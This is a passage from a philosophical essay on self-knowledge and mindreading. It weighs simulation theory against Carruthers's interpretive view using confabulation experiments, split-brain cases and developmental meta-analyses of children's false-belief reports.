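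This improves on Nichols and Stich's monitor, since they don't explain how it distinguishes beliefs from desires. But critics have raised one of their objections to that monitor against Goldman too. Different kinds of attitude presumably occur in different parts of the brain, so each would need its own connection to the introspective mechanism. Damage to one connection should then leave a patient able to report her beliefs but not her desires, or her hopes but not her fears. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is implausible that self-knowledge can be impaired in so many separate ways. If the labels do combine a few scales, however, a patient who lost the positive and negative scale should instead confuse hope with despair and desire with aversion, though she might still report how certain she was. Goldman's proposal would be easier to test if he could say which neural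 properties the mechanism detects. With the 1993 theory, people could at least check for the feelings, even if they failed to find them.

### When one's own knowledge leaks in

Goldman argues for simulation mainly from the mistake of letting one's own mental states affect one's judgments about someone else's. Suppose the clerk has heard over the phone that Mr Tees's plane is coming back to the gate with a minor fault, so he will be able to board after all. Mr Tees doesn't know this yet. To simulate him correctly, she has to keep the good news out of her pretend inputs, which Goldman calls quarantining. If she fails, her own relief affects the result and she expects Mr Tees to be calmer than he is.

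People often make egocentric errors of this sort. Psychologists call one version the curse of knowledge, the tendency to assume that other people know what we know. Simulation explains these errors well. The clerk uses the same processes for her own reactions and for imagined ones, her own states are already active, and holding them back takes effort. It is less obvious why someone applying a theory would make these errors. A chemist who rejects an old theory of combustion can still work out what it predicts, and the clerk should likewise be able to reason from "Mr Tees believes that the plane has gone" whatever she believes herself.

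But theory-theorists can explain the curse of knowledge too. The psychologist Alan Leslie thinks that children have an innate mechanism for attributing beliefs, and that by default it attributes beliefs that match reality. This default is sensible because most everyday beliefs are true. For the mechanism to attribute a false belief, another process has to inhibit the default and select a different content. If the inhibition fails, the clerk will assume, without simulating Mr Tees, that he knows about the fault.

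The two explanations may differ in how well they account for mistakes about other people's preferences. Suppose that the clerk is terrified of flying and suspects that Mr Tees is secretly relieved. Simulation predicts this mistake without any added assumption. Leslie's default applies to facts about the world, and the clerk's fear isn't one of the facts Mr Tees might be right about. A theory-theorist would therefore have to add that people assume others share their preferences. That assumption is easy to add, but the theory would then accommodate the mistake without having predicted it.

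Other mistakes fit theory-theory better. Stich and Nichols pointed to experiments in which people regularly mispredict others even though they seem to have all the relevant information. In one, people who choose their own lottery ticket want far more money to give it up than people who are handed one, and hardly anybody predicts this. A simulator who fed in the right pretend states should get the right answer, since the same quirk would affect her. A theory-theorist can say that our folk theory is wrong about lottery tickets. Simulation theorists reply that people in such experiments may not have imagined the situation in the right way, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that problems with the studies make the force of the objection unclear.

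Egocentric errors are therefore moderately good evidence for simulation, but not much evidence for Goldman's claim about introspection. The clerk makes a mistake because her own knowledge or fear gets into the process. She would make the same mistake even if she never classified the result by introspection.

### Harris on what children have to learn

The developmental psychologist Paul Harris used simulation to explain how children come to understand other people. He starts from the fact that young children can accurately report what they are currently thinking, pretending, seeing or wanting long before they pass false-belief tasks. These states are salient to children, who use imagination to project them onto others. In Harris's view, the improvement between ages three and five is in children's imaginative flexibility rather than their theory of mind.

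A three-year-old at an airport window sees Mr Tees's plane come back. She can easily imagine wanting to go on holiday, even if she'd rather stay at the airport. But if someone asks where Mr Tees thinks his plane is, she will probably say it is at the gate, because she can't yet set aside what she sees. An older child can pretend the plane is in the air and work out what Mr Tees would think and do.

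If children start from their own current states, as Harris proposes, they should be noticeably better at reporting these states than at reporting other people's. Theory-theorists don't make this prediction. Harris noted that some published results, including results from theory-theorists, seemed to show this difference. As Davies explains, the prediction doesn't cover the self question in the unexpected contents task. A child who now knows that the crayon box holds candles has to set this knowledge aside to recover her earlier belief, much as she would to work out another person's. Harris therefore expects the self question to be about as hard as the question about another person. This is a reasonable reply to Gopnik, but it means that one of the best-known results about children's self-knowledge doesn't support Harris's account either.

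Gopnik and Henry Wellman, who also defends theory-theory, also challenged him to explain why children who misreport their past beliefs can often report their past desires and perceptions correctly. If the difficulty lies in setting aside a present state, a present desire should be about as hard to set aside as a present belief. A simulation theorist can answer that recovering an old belief requires the child to imagine the world as other than she knows it to be, while recovering an old desire does not. A theory-theorist can answer that desire is a simpler concept than belief. Both answers are plausible and fit the result.

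Harris also says less than Goldman about how self-knowledge works. His account requires that children be aware of their current mental states, but it doesn't require that they detect those states by a neural code.

### Gordon's simulation without introspection

Gordon thinks that Goldman misdescribes what the clerk imagines. The clerk could picture herself, with her own temperament and evening plans, standing where Mr Tees is. But she could also imagine being Mr Tees. In that case "I" refers to him while she keeps up the pretence, as it refers to Hamlet when the actor playing him says it on stage. Gordon calls this "a transformation" rather than a transfer. Within the simulation the state belongs to Mr Tees from the start, so the clerk doesn't first find it in herself and then attribute it to him.

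The clerk still has to get from imagining Mr Tees's situation to saying what he believes. Gordon explains this step with what he calls an ascent routine, an idea he takes from the philosopher Gareth Evans. To find out whether you believe something, you consider whether it is so, as with the question about whales. Gordon also uses the routine inside a simulation, as he did with Tom's belief about Fido. The clerk imagines being Mr Tees and asks whether he would have caught his plane in lighter traffic. Her answer is yes, so she says that Mr Tees believes he would have caught it.

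A simulation account need not be self-first. Gordon's clerk uses her own mind to understand Mr Tees without first having to know anything about it. Goldman's version of simulation implies that children ascribe mental states to themselves before they ascribe them to others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that other versions seem to imply the opposite, so a finding that children understand themselves and others at the same time would count against Goldman's version without refuting simulation in general.

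Gordon also explains how children begin to talk about their own mental states. A small child who says "I want this one" in a toy shop is trying to get the toy, not describing her mind, but her words are usually true if we take them as a description. She learns to describe her desires reliably by first expressing them. This isn't yet full understanding, and Gordon accepts that someone could put "I believe that" in front of every assertion without grasping what belief is. To understand her own beliefs as beliefs, she must separate them from the facts and see that they might be false, as other people's can be. It would be natural for her to learn this by simulating people who disagree with her. If so, part of self-knowledge would depend on understanding others, which is nearly the reverse of Goldman's view.

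Gordon's account of belief reports faces a technical difficulty with conditionals. He holds that to say Mr Tees believes the plane has gone is to assert, within a simulation of Mr Tees, that the plane has gone. But somebody who says "If Mr Tees believes that the plane has gone, he will go home" hasn't asserted that the plane has gone, either as herself or as Mr Tees. Gordon suggests that she supposes it within the simulation and sees what she would decide to do. He admits that this doesn't cover every sentence of this kind. Davies thinks the problem may be solvable. Goldman doesn't face it, since for him a belief report is an ordinary judgement about another person.

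### Telling hope from despair

Goldman objects that Gordon's ascent routine works only for belief. The clerk can learn whether Mr Tees believes the plane has gone by considering whether it has, but she can't learn this way whether he is annoyed about it, resigned to it or secretly glad. Michael gives the example of Sammy, who says "The Yankees will win." His friend Gertrude hears that he is in despair and so knows not to offer him champagne. If she only reused the content of his remark, she could not distinguish despair from hope or from a neutral prediction. Goldman concludes that a simulator must be aware of something besides the content, and that introspection provides it.

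Carruthers makes a similar objection, and adds decisions, intentions, wondering and supposing to the list of states that the ascent routine leaves out. For example, the man in the living room could consider where the book was, but he couldn't discover from this whether he had decided to fetch it.

Michael tries to defend Gordon by accepting Goldman's three scales but denying that people must detect their own settings on them. When someone says cautiously "I believe Stockholm is larger than Oslo", her words express her uncertainty, much as a cry expresses pain, without her having looked inward and found it. Likewise, imagining Sammy's situation could put Gertrude in a mood that shapes what she expects him to do, without her noticing the mood.

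Michael's evidence comes from experiments that Persaud and colleagues published in 2007. In one of them, people drew cards from packs with different payoffs and placed bets on their choices. They did better than chance while saying that they were guessing, but they didn't bet more when they had chosen well. Michael admits that this favours Goldman, because it suggests that a feeling of confidence has to be conscious before it can affect a decision to bet. In another condition, people first rated each pack from -10 to +10 and said which one they would pick if they could have only one. Their bets then followed their performance much more closely. Michael argues that they became aware of their confidence by thinking about the packs and predicting their own choices, rather than by looking into their minds.

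This is a fair reading of the experiment, although the questions may simply have prompted people to introspect. The experiment also concerns only confidence, whereas Gertrude's problem was to tell a hopeful state from a despairing one. If people discover how confident they are from what they would choose, they are learning about a mental state from their actual or expected behaviour, which Carruthers would call self-interpretation. Michael's reply may therefore defend Gordon against Goldman only by bringing him closer to the mindreading-first view.

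### Carruthers on the foundations of simulation

Carruthers accepts that people simulate, but he objects to Goldman's claim that introspection is the foundation of mindreading. His best argument starts from Goldman's concession that theory guides the choice of what to pretend. The clerk could have pretended any number of things about Mr Tees, but she chose his wish to catch the plane and the five minutes, and ignored the colour of his suitcase. Goldman concedes that theory also guides her when she has to explain what someone has done. If Mr Tees slams his ticket on the desk, she tries out pretend states until she finds one that would lead her to do the same, and she needs some theory to tell her which of the endless possibilities to try.

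To simulate other people, a person needs a theory of what beliefs and desires lead to. If that theory is innate, or if she learned it by watching others, then simulation depends on knowledge that introspection didn't supply, and Goldman's view would differ little from a theory-theory that allows people to simulate some of the time. To keep his view distinct, Goldman has to say that people first learn the theory from their own case. Carruthers doubts this, because children of very different general intelligence learn to explain and predict other people's behaviour at about the same age. If they had to discover the workings of their own minds by observation, he would expect the cleverer ones to be well ahead. This objection is weaker than the first, since constant practice might even out the differences, and children do vary somewhat in when they pass false-belief tasks.

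Goldman could weaken his claim and say that introspection supplies only the categories, such as wanting and believing, while knowledge of what these states cause comes from elsewhere. His account of mental concepts would still be self-first. But suppose a child's inner code labelled some of her states, and she had no idea that such states lead people to reach for things, ask for them and feel pleased to get them. She could sort her states correctly, but it would be odd to say that she had the concept of wanting. At least some of the theory of what wanting causes seems to be part of the concept, and Goldman would have to explain how children acquire it.

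Carruthers also argues that the account makes false predictions. If mindreading depends on introspection, introspection should have evolved first and should develop first in childhood. There should also be people who can introspect normally but can't read other minds, for instance because they have lost the ability to project their states onto others. Carruthers finds no convincing examples, and he denies that autism is one. People who can read other minds but can't introspect would count equally against Goldman's account, since someone who couldn't classify her own states should not be able to attribute them to others by simulation.

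Carruthers thinks that people's sincere reports of thoughts they never had count against the kind of introspection that Goldman's account needs. Goldman answers that people use two methods, sometimes interpreting themselves and sometimes introspecting.

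## Whether errors about one's own thoughts rule out introspection

Carruthers's main evidence against introspection is that people sometimes sincerely report thoughts they almost certainly never had, a form of what psychologists call confabulation. Suppose the man in the living room gets up only because his leg has gone numb, just after a friend has disputed a quotation. The friend will probably guess that he has decided to fetch the book. If the man learns of his decisions only by interpreting himself, he might make the same mistake from the same cue, with no sense that he is guessing. But if he can introspect his decisions, he should be able to tell that he hasn't made one.

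Many of the mistakes that researchers have found are about the causes of a choice or about past attitudes, and both kinds are compatible with introspection. A woman can know what she wants without knowing what made her want it, just as she can know that she has a headache without knowing that wine caused it. Mistakes about past attitudes may just be failures of memory. Only a mistake about what one thinks, wants or intends now counts directly against introspection.

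### Reasons for choosing

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) reviewed evidence that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their responses. In the best-known experiment, shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. They favoured the pair on the far right, choosing it about four times as often as the pair on the far left, according to PsyBlog's *What We Don’t Know About Shopping, Reading, Watching TV and Judging People*. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare report that no shopper mentioned the position of the stockings, and that virtually all denied its influence when asked about it directly.

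These shoppers were wrong about the cause of their choice, but they may have been right about their own opinions. A woman who says she chose the last pair because it felt softer may really have thought it felt softer, even if its position made her think so. In *Verbal Reports and 'Real' Reasons*, Sandis argues that people often correctly report the considerations they acted on but have little idea why those considerations influenced them. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) similarly argues that sceptical interpretations of the stocking study are wrong about what introspection is supposed to reveal. If so, the study is poor evidence against the claim that people can introspect their judgements, though it does show how easily people make up an explanation without realising it.

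Keeling (2018), in *Confabulation and rational obligations for self-knowledge*, suggests that people confabulate because they want to have met an obligation to explain their attitudes by giving reasons, and that confabulation is compatible with a distinctive kind of access to oneself. Rimkevičius (2020), in *The Interpretive-Sensory Access Theory of Self-Knowledge*, replies that this desire can't explain every case, because people also misreport mere causes, which aren't reasons. People's explanations of themselves also often closely resemble their explanations of others in similar circumstances, as a mindreading-first theorist would expect.

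A later group of experiments comes closer to the attitudes themselves. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (2006), Hall, Johansson and colleagues complained that no research programme was continuing Nisbett and Wilson's work, and offered choice blindness as a remedy. Johansson, Hall and colleagues had introduced this method in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005). According to NEJM Clinician, 120 people looked at 15 pairs of photographs of women and chose the more attractive face in each pair. They had two seconds, five seconds or as long as they liked. On six trials, the experimenter handed them a photograph and asked why they had chosen it. On three of those six, the experimenter had used a conjuring trick to hand over the photograph they had not chosen.

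People missed 60 to 80 per cent of the switches, according to *People confabulate with high confidence* (Rebouillat, Leonetti and Kouider, 2021). A man might say he liked a woman's earrings when the woman he had picked wasn't wearing any. The British Psychological Society reports that people's explanations for the switched faces were as detailed, emotional and confident as those for the faces they had actually chosen. Johansson told the society's digest that later interviews had ruled out the possibility that people had noticed the switch but were afraid to say so.

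The man is wrong about a choice he made a few seconds ago and about his reasons for it. He may still be right about his present preference, since he is now looking at the second woman and may well find her attractive. The same is true of an experiment by Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024), *The right face at the wrong place*, which produced the opposite mistake. When people reached the outcome they wanted through an incorrect movement, they rejected that outcome with very high confidence. They seem to have treated their own movement as evidence of what they had chosen, much as an observer would.

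### Split-brain patients

Surgeons have sometimes treated severe epilepsy by cutting the nerve fibres that connect the two halves of the brain. The neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga studied patients after this operation. He could show a word or picture to one half of the brain at a time, and in most patients only the left half can produce speech. In a case that Carruthers often cites, the experimenters flashed the instruction "walk" to the right half of a patient's brain. The patient got up and started to leave. When asked where he was going, he said he was going to get a Coke.

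This looks like a mistake about a present intention. The speaking half of the brain had not seen the instruction, so it seems to have come up with an intention that explained the walking. But the operation had also cut the connection through which that half might have detected what the other half was doing, so a believer in introspection would expect such a patient to fall back on interpretation. The patient may also have formed the intention to get a Coke after finding himself on his feet, in which case he reported it correctly.

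### Opinions about tuition fees

Other experiments test present opinions in people with intact brains. In 1980 the psychologists Gary Wells and Richard Petty told students that the study was meant to test whether headphones stayed comfortable when the wearer moved. Some students nodded and others shook their heads while they listened to an editorial in favour of raising tuition fees to $750. When the experimenters later asked what the fee should be, the nodders suggested $646 on average, the head-shakers $467, and students who had kept still $582.

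The students were reporting what they thought at that moment, so a mistake would count against introspection. But nodding may have changed what they thought. Petty and Pablo Briñol later found that when the arguments were weak, nodding made people agree less. They concluded that nodding makes people more confident in whatever they are already thinking, including "that's a bad argument". A mindreading-first theorist can say that the students took their nods as a sign that they agreed with their silent comments. This might explain why they became more confident, but it doesn't show that they misreported their resulting opinions.

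Carruthers puts more weight on experiments on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their actions conflict with their beliefs. In a typical experiment, students who oppose a rise in tuition fees write an essay in favour of it. The experimenters lead some to think they have little choice, and have the others sign a statement that they are taking part freely. Afterwards, only the students who think they chose freely report a changed opinion. They may say they are only weakly opposed to the rise, or even that they support it, although their essays typically argue no better than those of the other group.

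Carruthers explains the result in this way:

1. The students' mindreading systems interpret them as having freely done something bad, so they feel bad.
2. When they see the questionnaire, they rehearse possible answers and choose the one that feels best. "I don't really oppose it" makes the essay seem less bad.
3. They hear themselves give this answer and interpret it as they would interpret anyone's sincere remark. They now believe something false about their own opinion.

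Carruthers argues that if the students could introspect their opposition to the rise, they would know they were lying, which should make them feel worse. The philosopher Dominic Murphy, who otherwise sympathises with Carruthers, objects that the students may have changed their minds and then reported their new opinions correctly. People change their minds for irrational reasons, and wanting to feel better could be one of them.

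Carruthers replies that the students change what they say only when asked, and that they take the first opportunity they get to feel better. If the first question is how important tuition fees are, they say the issue is unimportant and then report the same opposition to the rise as before. He can think of no mechanism by which a question would replace one belief with another.

This dismisses Murphy's suggestion too quickly. Many students probably had no exact degree of opposition in memory and had to work out an answer when they saw the questionnaire. If they chose the answer that felt best and then kept that opinion, the question would have changed their minds. Murphy's suggestion is less convincing for students who said weeks earlier that the issue was very important to them and now say that it isn't. Asking them again later might not settle this, because a mistaken report can become true.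 Vogel and colleagues found that when people wrongly rejected an outcome they had wanted, their later preferences changed.

The philosopher Jordi Fernández objects that we don't decide what strangers believe by asking which answer would make us feel better. So if the students are mistaken, their mistake seems unlike the ones people make about others. Carruthers answers that the feeling affects only what the students say, and that their own words then mislead them, as they would mislead a listener. This defends the parallel with mistakes about others, but it means that the students interpret their own opinions only at the third step, after they have spoken. The first two steps explain why a student would say something false, and they would explain it equally well if she had introspective access to her opinion and failed to use it.

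### One method or two

Goldman accepts that people confabulate, as do Nichols and Stich. They think people usually introspect their attitudes, and interpret themselves when introspection can't provide an answer. Carruthers objects that people notice no difference between the two supposed methods, and that nobody has given a principled account of when people use each one.

Fiala and Nichols (2009), in *Confabulation, confidence, and introspection*, doubt that people notice no difference between introspecting and confabulating. They point out that nobody had asked the participants in these experiments whether they thought they were introspecting. Typical confabulations also sound hesitant. One participant who had tolerated unusually strong electric shocks began his explanation with "Gee, I don't really know". When Gazzaniga asked a split-brain patient called Joe why he had drawn a saw, which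 only his right hemisphere had seen, Joe said "I dunno". If people are usually confident when they introspect and unsure when they confabulate, they may be using different processes.

Fiala and Nichols admit that these are anecdotes. Rebouillat and colleagues tested confidence more systematically in 30 people. Participants looked at a face and a spiral superimposed on a screen and chose which to attend to, while a computer estimated their choice from electrical activity at the scalp. The screen then showed one of the two pictures as feedback, which matched the computer's estimate on three quarters of the trials and contradicted it on the rest. Participants knew that the feedback was sometimes false. Their reports of what they had attended to matched the computer's estimate 71 per cent of the time after matching feedback and 57 per cent after contradictory feedback. The reports matched the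 estimate more often when the brain signal was stronger, so people weren't simply repeating what the screen showed.

After matching feedback, confident reports were more accurate than unsure ones. After contradictory feedback, confident reports were right only 46 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent for unsure ones. This is evidence against the idea that hesitation is generally a sign of confabulation. But the computer was right on only about 78 per cent of the training trials. When it was wrong, the supposedly false feedback was true, and participants who confidently agreed with it were correct. Rebouillat and colleagues checked that the computer's errors did not explain the effect of signal strength, but some of the confident confabulations may still have been correct reports. The experiment also doesn't show that people introspect decisions, because participants could have remembered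 which picture they had been looking at, and Carruthers accepts that people have direct access to visual experience.

Even if people can't tell introspection from interpretation, they may still use both. Someone may be unable to tell whether she remembers a childhood party or has reconstructed it from photographs, but this doesn't show that she never remembers anything. Carruthers can reply that the simpler theory does without introspection, since both sides already accept interpretation and it feels just like introspection. That is a fair point if interpretation can explain all the successes as well as the failures.

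Carruthers's second objection is harder to answer. The mindreading-first view predicts that people will make mistakes about themselves whenever they have cues of the sort that would mislead them about someone else. A two-method theorist who waits for the result of each experiment before saying that introspection failed in it predicts nothing. Georges Rey, a philosopher who believes in introspection, answers with a comparison to vision. People who are concentrating on one thing can miss another in plain sight, but they aren't blind. He thinks the brain may attach tags to attitudes that identify them as fears, hopes or judgements, and people may sometimes fail to attend to the tags. Carruthers compares these tags to fairies at the bottom of the garden that disappear whenever anyone looks for them.

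A two-method theorist can say in advance where introspection should fail. It shouldn't reveal the causes of a choice, and it should be unreliable about attitudes that are weak or have already passed. When someone has a strong opinion and is thinking about it, misleading cues should have little effect. Rebouillat and colleagues note that choice blindness is rare when the options are familiar, such as known brands or political preferences. This fits the two-method view, although a mindreading-first theorist can say that people have more evidence about familiar preferences. The essay experiments fit it less well, since they can produce large changes even on matters the students consider important.

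The philosopher Joëlle Proust draws a different principled division, between doing a task and watching someone else do it. She cites research by Koriat and Rakefet Ackerman on people who studied pairs of items for as long as they liked. The learners correctly took a long study time as a sign that they would struggle to remember the pair, while people who watched someone else study assumed that more time meant better learning. Proust concludes that doing a task gives people access to cues that play no part in an observer's theory. Carruthers replies that the learners' mindreading systems could have learned the correct rule from experience, a chance the observers didn't have. He also says that a feeling of difficulty isn't yet a thought about one's own mind. Both replies are reasonable, but the first makes his prediction less precise. If people can learn different rules for themselves and for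 others, mistakes about oneself need not always match mistakes about others.

Andreotta (2020), in *Confabulation and Introspection*, goes further and denies that the patterns Carruthers finds in the data exist. He accepts that people sometimes misreport their attitudes, but not that these errors show they lack introspection. This seems largely right about the stockings and the photographs, where the clear mistakes concern causes and past choices. But the essay experiments do give Carruthers some of the pattern he needs, if the students' opinions hadn't really changed. Carruthers's objection therefore works against a two-method view that doesn't specify when introspection should succeed, but it doesn't rule out introspection.

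### Thoughts without words or images

If people know their attitudes only by interpreting sensory cues, they should never be aware of a thought without such a cue. Some volunteers in Hurlburt's beeper studies seem to be counterexamples, since they reported definite thoughts without any words or images. These reports are better evidence for introspection than ordinary accurate self-reports are, because if they are correct, the volunteers apparently had nothing to interpret.

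Carruthers doubts that the cues were really missing. According to Rimkevičius, Carruthers thinks a sentence or image may have come just before or after the moment the volunteer had to describe, or may have been so brief or fragmentary that the volunteer forgot it, especially with a beep interrupting. Carruthers adds that the reports are inconsistent. Some people never report unsymbolized thinking, others rarely do, and some later withdraw their reports.

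The withdrawn reports are a problem for believers in unsymbolized thinking. Differences between people's reports are less of a problem, since their minds may differ. Volunteers may also have forgotten the cues, because a person can remember a conclusion after forgetting the evidence for it. But this explanation makes the theory hard to test, because Carruthers can count any image a volunteer reports as the cue and, if she reports none, say she forgot it. To support Carruthers, researchers would need independent evidence that the unreported words or images had occurred.

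Rey addresses the problem with what he calls meditative cases, in which someone lies still with his eyes closed and has hardly any behaviour to interpret. He imagines lying awake when a picture of an argument with a neighbour comes into his mind. He knows whether he feels resentment of what she said, shame at what he said, or irritation with the city for not marking the boundary between their properties, even though the picture would fit any of the three.

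Carruthers compares the case to a telephone call, in which we can hear that a friend is afraid or hopeful without seeing her. In Rey's case there may also be slight movements of the facial muscles. Concepts such as "wrong" or "threatening" may be part of the mental picture too, so that Rey sees the neighbour's remark as wrong, just as people see an object as a car. This last suggestion might explain how he recognises resentment. It also brings Carruthers quite close to Rey, since a picture that already includes the judgement "wrong" does much of what a tag would do.

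Rimkevičius takes Rey's reasoning to imply that people will report more non-sensory thoughts when they have little around them to interpret, and finds no evidence that they do. In a pilot study, people resting in a brain scanner reported no fewer sensory experiences than usual. An expert meditator in an earlier case study reported unusually many sensory experiences. Rimkevičius advises caution because the samples were very small. The studies also do not address Rey's main point, since he had a vivid picture of the argument and still needed to know how he felt about it.

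### Ten years of the interpretive theory

Rimkevičius examined these reports while reviewing six predictions that Carruthers had drawn from his theory about a decade earlier. Two of the predictions concern sensory cues and misleading evidence, and the other four concern child development, mental disorders, people's control of their own minds, and other animals. He concludes that the theory is still empirically adequate because every challenge so far has a reasonable answer. That is a fairly low standard for choosing between theories, since defenders of introspection can often give reasonable answers too.

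On decisions, he finds that two older studies that Carruthers relied on heavily may be too flawed to support Carruthers's conclusions. Better studies show that people sometimes deny a decision they made, and studies of choice blindness show that they sometimes claim one decision after making another. None of these newer studies shows people claiming to have made a decision when they made none, which is the mistake the man with the numb leg would make.

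Rimkevičius also discusses a patient whose hands both made inappropriate movements. The patient said he had intended the movements of his right hand but not those of his left. If he was interpreting his own behaviour, it is hard to see why he treated the hands differently. A damaged introspective mechanism doesn't easily explain the difference either, because he could still report his intentions for one hand, and interpretation could presumably have supplied an answer for the other. Rimkevičius concedes that the case is difficult for Carruthers, but warns against concluding much from a single patient.

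## How preschoolers report their own and others' false beliefs

Three-year-olds misreport their own attitudes more readily than adults, who do so mostly when an experimenter has arranged something unusual, such as swapping a photograph. After looking into a crayon box and finding candles, most three-year-olds say that they had thought it held candles, and that another person who hasn't looked inside will think so too. In *How we know our minds*, Gopnik treated this parallel as evidence that children apply the same theory to themselves and to others. On this view, children stop making both mistakes at about four, when they come to understand that minds represent the world and can misrepresent it.

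The argument works only if children find the two questions about equally hard and a child who could introspect would find the question about their own belief easy. Both assumptions have turned out to be doubtful.

### Simpler explanations of the error

Perner, Leekam and Wimmer (1987), in *Three-year-olds' difficulty with false belief*, tested whether children say "candles" because they have forgotten what happened or misunderstood the question. Younger three-year-olds still failed when they remembered the essential facts and when the experimenters tried to prevent misunderstandings. The researchers concluded that these children can't yet give one statement two truth values, treating "there are crayons in the box" as false in fact but true for someone who believes it.

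Unlike Perner and his colleagues, Gopnik and Astington found that children could report another person's false belief more easily than their own. To check memory, they asked three-year-olds what had been in a container earlier, instead of what the children had thought was in it. Saltmarsh (1995) reports in *Realism and Representation in Children's Early Conception of Mind* that the children had no difficulty with this.

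Children might instead be embarrassed to have been wrong. In *Against the Cartesian view of mind*, Wimmer and Hartl (1991) tested this by seating each child next to Kasperl, a puppet from German television who is well known for his mistakes. A child who wanted to hide her own error would have no reason to hide Kasperl's. But three-year-olds said that Kasperl had known the real contents as often as they said it of themselves.

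Wimmer and Hartl also changed the procedure so that the child's first belief was true:

1. The child sees a closed box and says what she thinks is in it.
2. The experimenter opens the box and she turns out to be right.
3. The experimenter replaces the usual contents with something unexpected and closes the box.
4. The experimenter asks what she had first thought was in it.

Three-year-olds usually got this right, although the same children failed the ordinary task. Wimmer and Hartl suggested that the children heard "what did you think was in the box?" as "what was in the box?" The two questions have the same answer if the child's first belief was true. In the ordinary task the box never held crayons, so a child who hears the question this way says "candles". If that is what happens, three-year-olds can follow the procedure and remember it, but they aren't thinking about their earlier belief.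 Wimmer and Hartl took their results as evidence against the Cartesian assumption that the mind is transparent to itself.

Saltmarsh later found that children also did better than usual in this changing-contents procedure when asked about a false belief. They couldn't have answered correctly just by reporting what used to be in the box. Saltmarsh suggested that three-year-olds have some understanding of belief, but that the facts in front of them attract too much of their attention. Bloom and German also apply their warning about the Sally-Anne task to the question about the child's own belief.

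### Pooling the studies

Results differed across studies on whether children find it harder to report their own false beliefs or other people's. In *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development*, Wellman, Cross and Watson (2001) combined 178 studies of false belief with 591 conditions. Children went from scoring below chance to scoring above it during the preschool years, in different countries and on different versions of the task. Questions about their own beliefs and questions about other people's did not differ significantly in difficulty.

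Wellman and his co-authors used this result against simulation theories that give priority to one's own experience, such as Harris's. If children understand other people by starting from themselves, self-understanding should develop first. Wellman's team also thought simulation theories had trouble explaining why children systematically misreport their own beliefs at all. This second objection is weak, since Harris expected young children to find questions about their own false beliefs hard.

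The objection about timing is better, but a difference that isn't statistically significant may still exist. If younger children were better at one question and older children at the other, averaging across ages would partly cancel out the two effects. There was a hint of this in the 2001 analysis, where the interaction between age and type of question (how much the gap between the questions changes with age) was small and narrowly missed significance.

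Sobel followed up this hint with three analyses of the unexpected contents task in children between three and five. The largest covered 91 papers and datasets, with 244 age groups or conditions and 9,201 data points, though many of these studies had asked only one of the two questions. Another used the 37 papers and datasets in which the same children answered both. The third used data from 1,231 children whom Sobel's own laboratory had tested between 2001 and 2012, nearly all with the crayon box. The other two analyses excluded his papers, so the laboratory data provided a separate check.

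In all three analyses, younger children did relatively better on the self question and older children relatively better on the other question. To compare groups, Sobel converted the proportion of correct answers, *p*, into a logit, which is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). The logit is 0 if half the children are right, about 1.1 if three quarters are, and about −1.1 if one quarter are. In the analysis of children who answered both questions, the fitted advantage of the self question was roughly

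2.91 − 0.06 × age in months.

This gives an advantage of 0.75 on a child's third birthday, almost nothing on the fourth, and a disadvantage of about 0.7 on the fifth. If a quarter of children who have just turned three correctly answer the question about another person's belief, that advantage means about 41 per cent correctly answer the question about their own. These figures are approximate because the published coefficients are rounded. In the largest analysis, the coefficients imply that the advantage becomes a disadvantage close to the fifth birthday, so the analysis is clearer evidence that the early advantage shrinks than that it reverses.

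Sobel also worked out why earlier researchers had missed the pattern. He repeatedly drew random samples from his 1,231 children and analysed each as a separate study. With 30 three-year-olds and 30 four-year-olds, only 1,054 of 10,000 samples showed a significant interaction, when chance alone would produce about 500. Even with 200 children in each age group, the number rose only to 4,373. The studies that asked both questions had about 35 children on average, so most of them were unlikely to detect the effect, and the opposite results of 1987 and 1988 may have been partly due to chance. The simulations show how hard an effect of that size is to detect, but they don't confirm that the effect is real, because the samples came from data in which Sobel had already found it.

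In Sobel's laboratory, the experimenter always asked about the other person's belief before asking about the child's own. This order could also have produced the pattern if children tend to change their answer when they hear a similar question again, because the younger ones would go from wrong to right and the older ones from right to wrong. But children who got the first question right were about as likely to switch as those who got it wrong (36 and 34 per cent). Sobel found the same pattern in the 37 conditions from other studies where the question about the child's own belief came first.

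The interaction is real and needs an explanation, but it is small. Adding it to the largest analysis raised the share of variation explained from 28 to 29 per cent. Age mattered much more, and children's ability to report their own false beliefs largely improves together with their ability to report other people's. In the laboratory sample, children who answered the question about their own belief correctly had about 2.7 times the odds of answering the question about another person's belief correctly, after adjusting for age. A shared concept of belief would explain this, but so would good memory or language skills, which help with both questions.

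### Early access and later hindsight

Sobel favours the explanation that young three-year-olds have some privileged access to their own knowledge, and that the self question later becomes a test of memory. He builds on Harris's 2018 suggestion that people have privileged access only to beliefs they take to be correct. Once a girl realises that she was wrong about the crayons, she revises her belief and can no longer find the old one by introspection, so she has to reconstruct it. A younger child who doesn't yet see that she should change her mind because of the candles may rely more on her own information than on any inference about other people.

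A child who reconstructs an earlier belief is open to hindsight bias, the tendency to remember past judgements as closer to what one now knows. In *Hindsight Bias and Developing Theories of Mind*, Bernstein, Atance and colleagues (2007) give the example of someone who guesses that the Statue of Liberty is 200 feet tall, learns that it is 151, and later remembers guessing 175. A four-year-old who has seen the candles may misremember her own belief in the same way, but when she is asked about a friend's belief, she has no memory to distort.

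In their first experiment, Bernstein and colleagues showed 72 children pictures and objects that gradually became clearer, and recorded when each child recognised them. The children then saw the same things again, knowing what they were, and judged when a puppet would recognise them. Three-, four- and five-year-olds all expected the puppet to recognise them too early. Children who showed more of this hindsight bias did worse on false-belief and similar tasks, even after the researchers allowed for age, language and the ability to suppress a response.

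This supports Sobel's explanation only indirectly. The children judged what Ernie would see, not what they had seen themselves, and most of the tasks combined self and other questions into one score. If present knowledge distorts judgements about Ernie, it should also make the question about another person harder. Sobel's explanation also requires the bias to be worse at four than at three, but Bernstein and colleagues found no change with age in this experiment. A later study by some of the same researchers found a difference in the direction Sobel predicts, but Sobel acknowledges that it was marginal or not significant.

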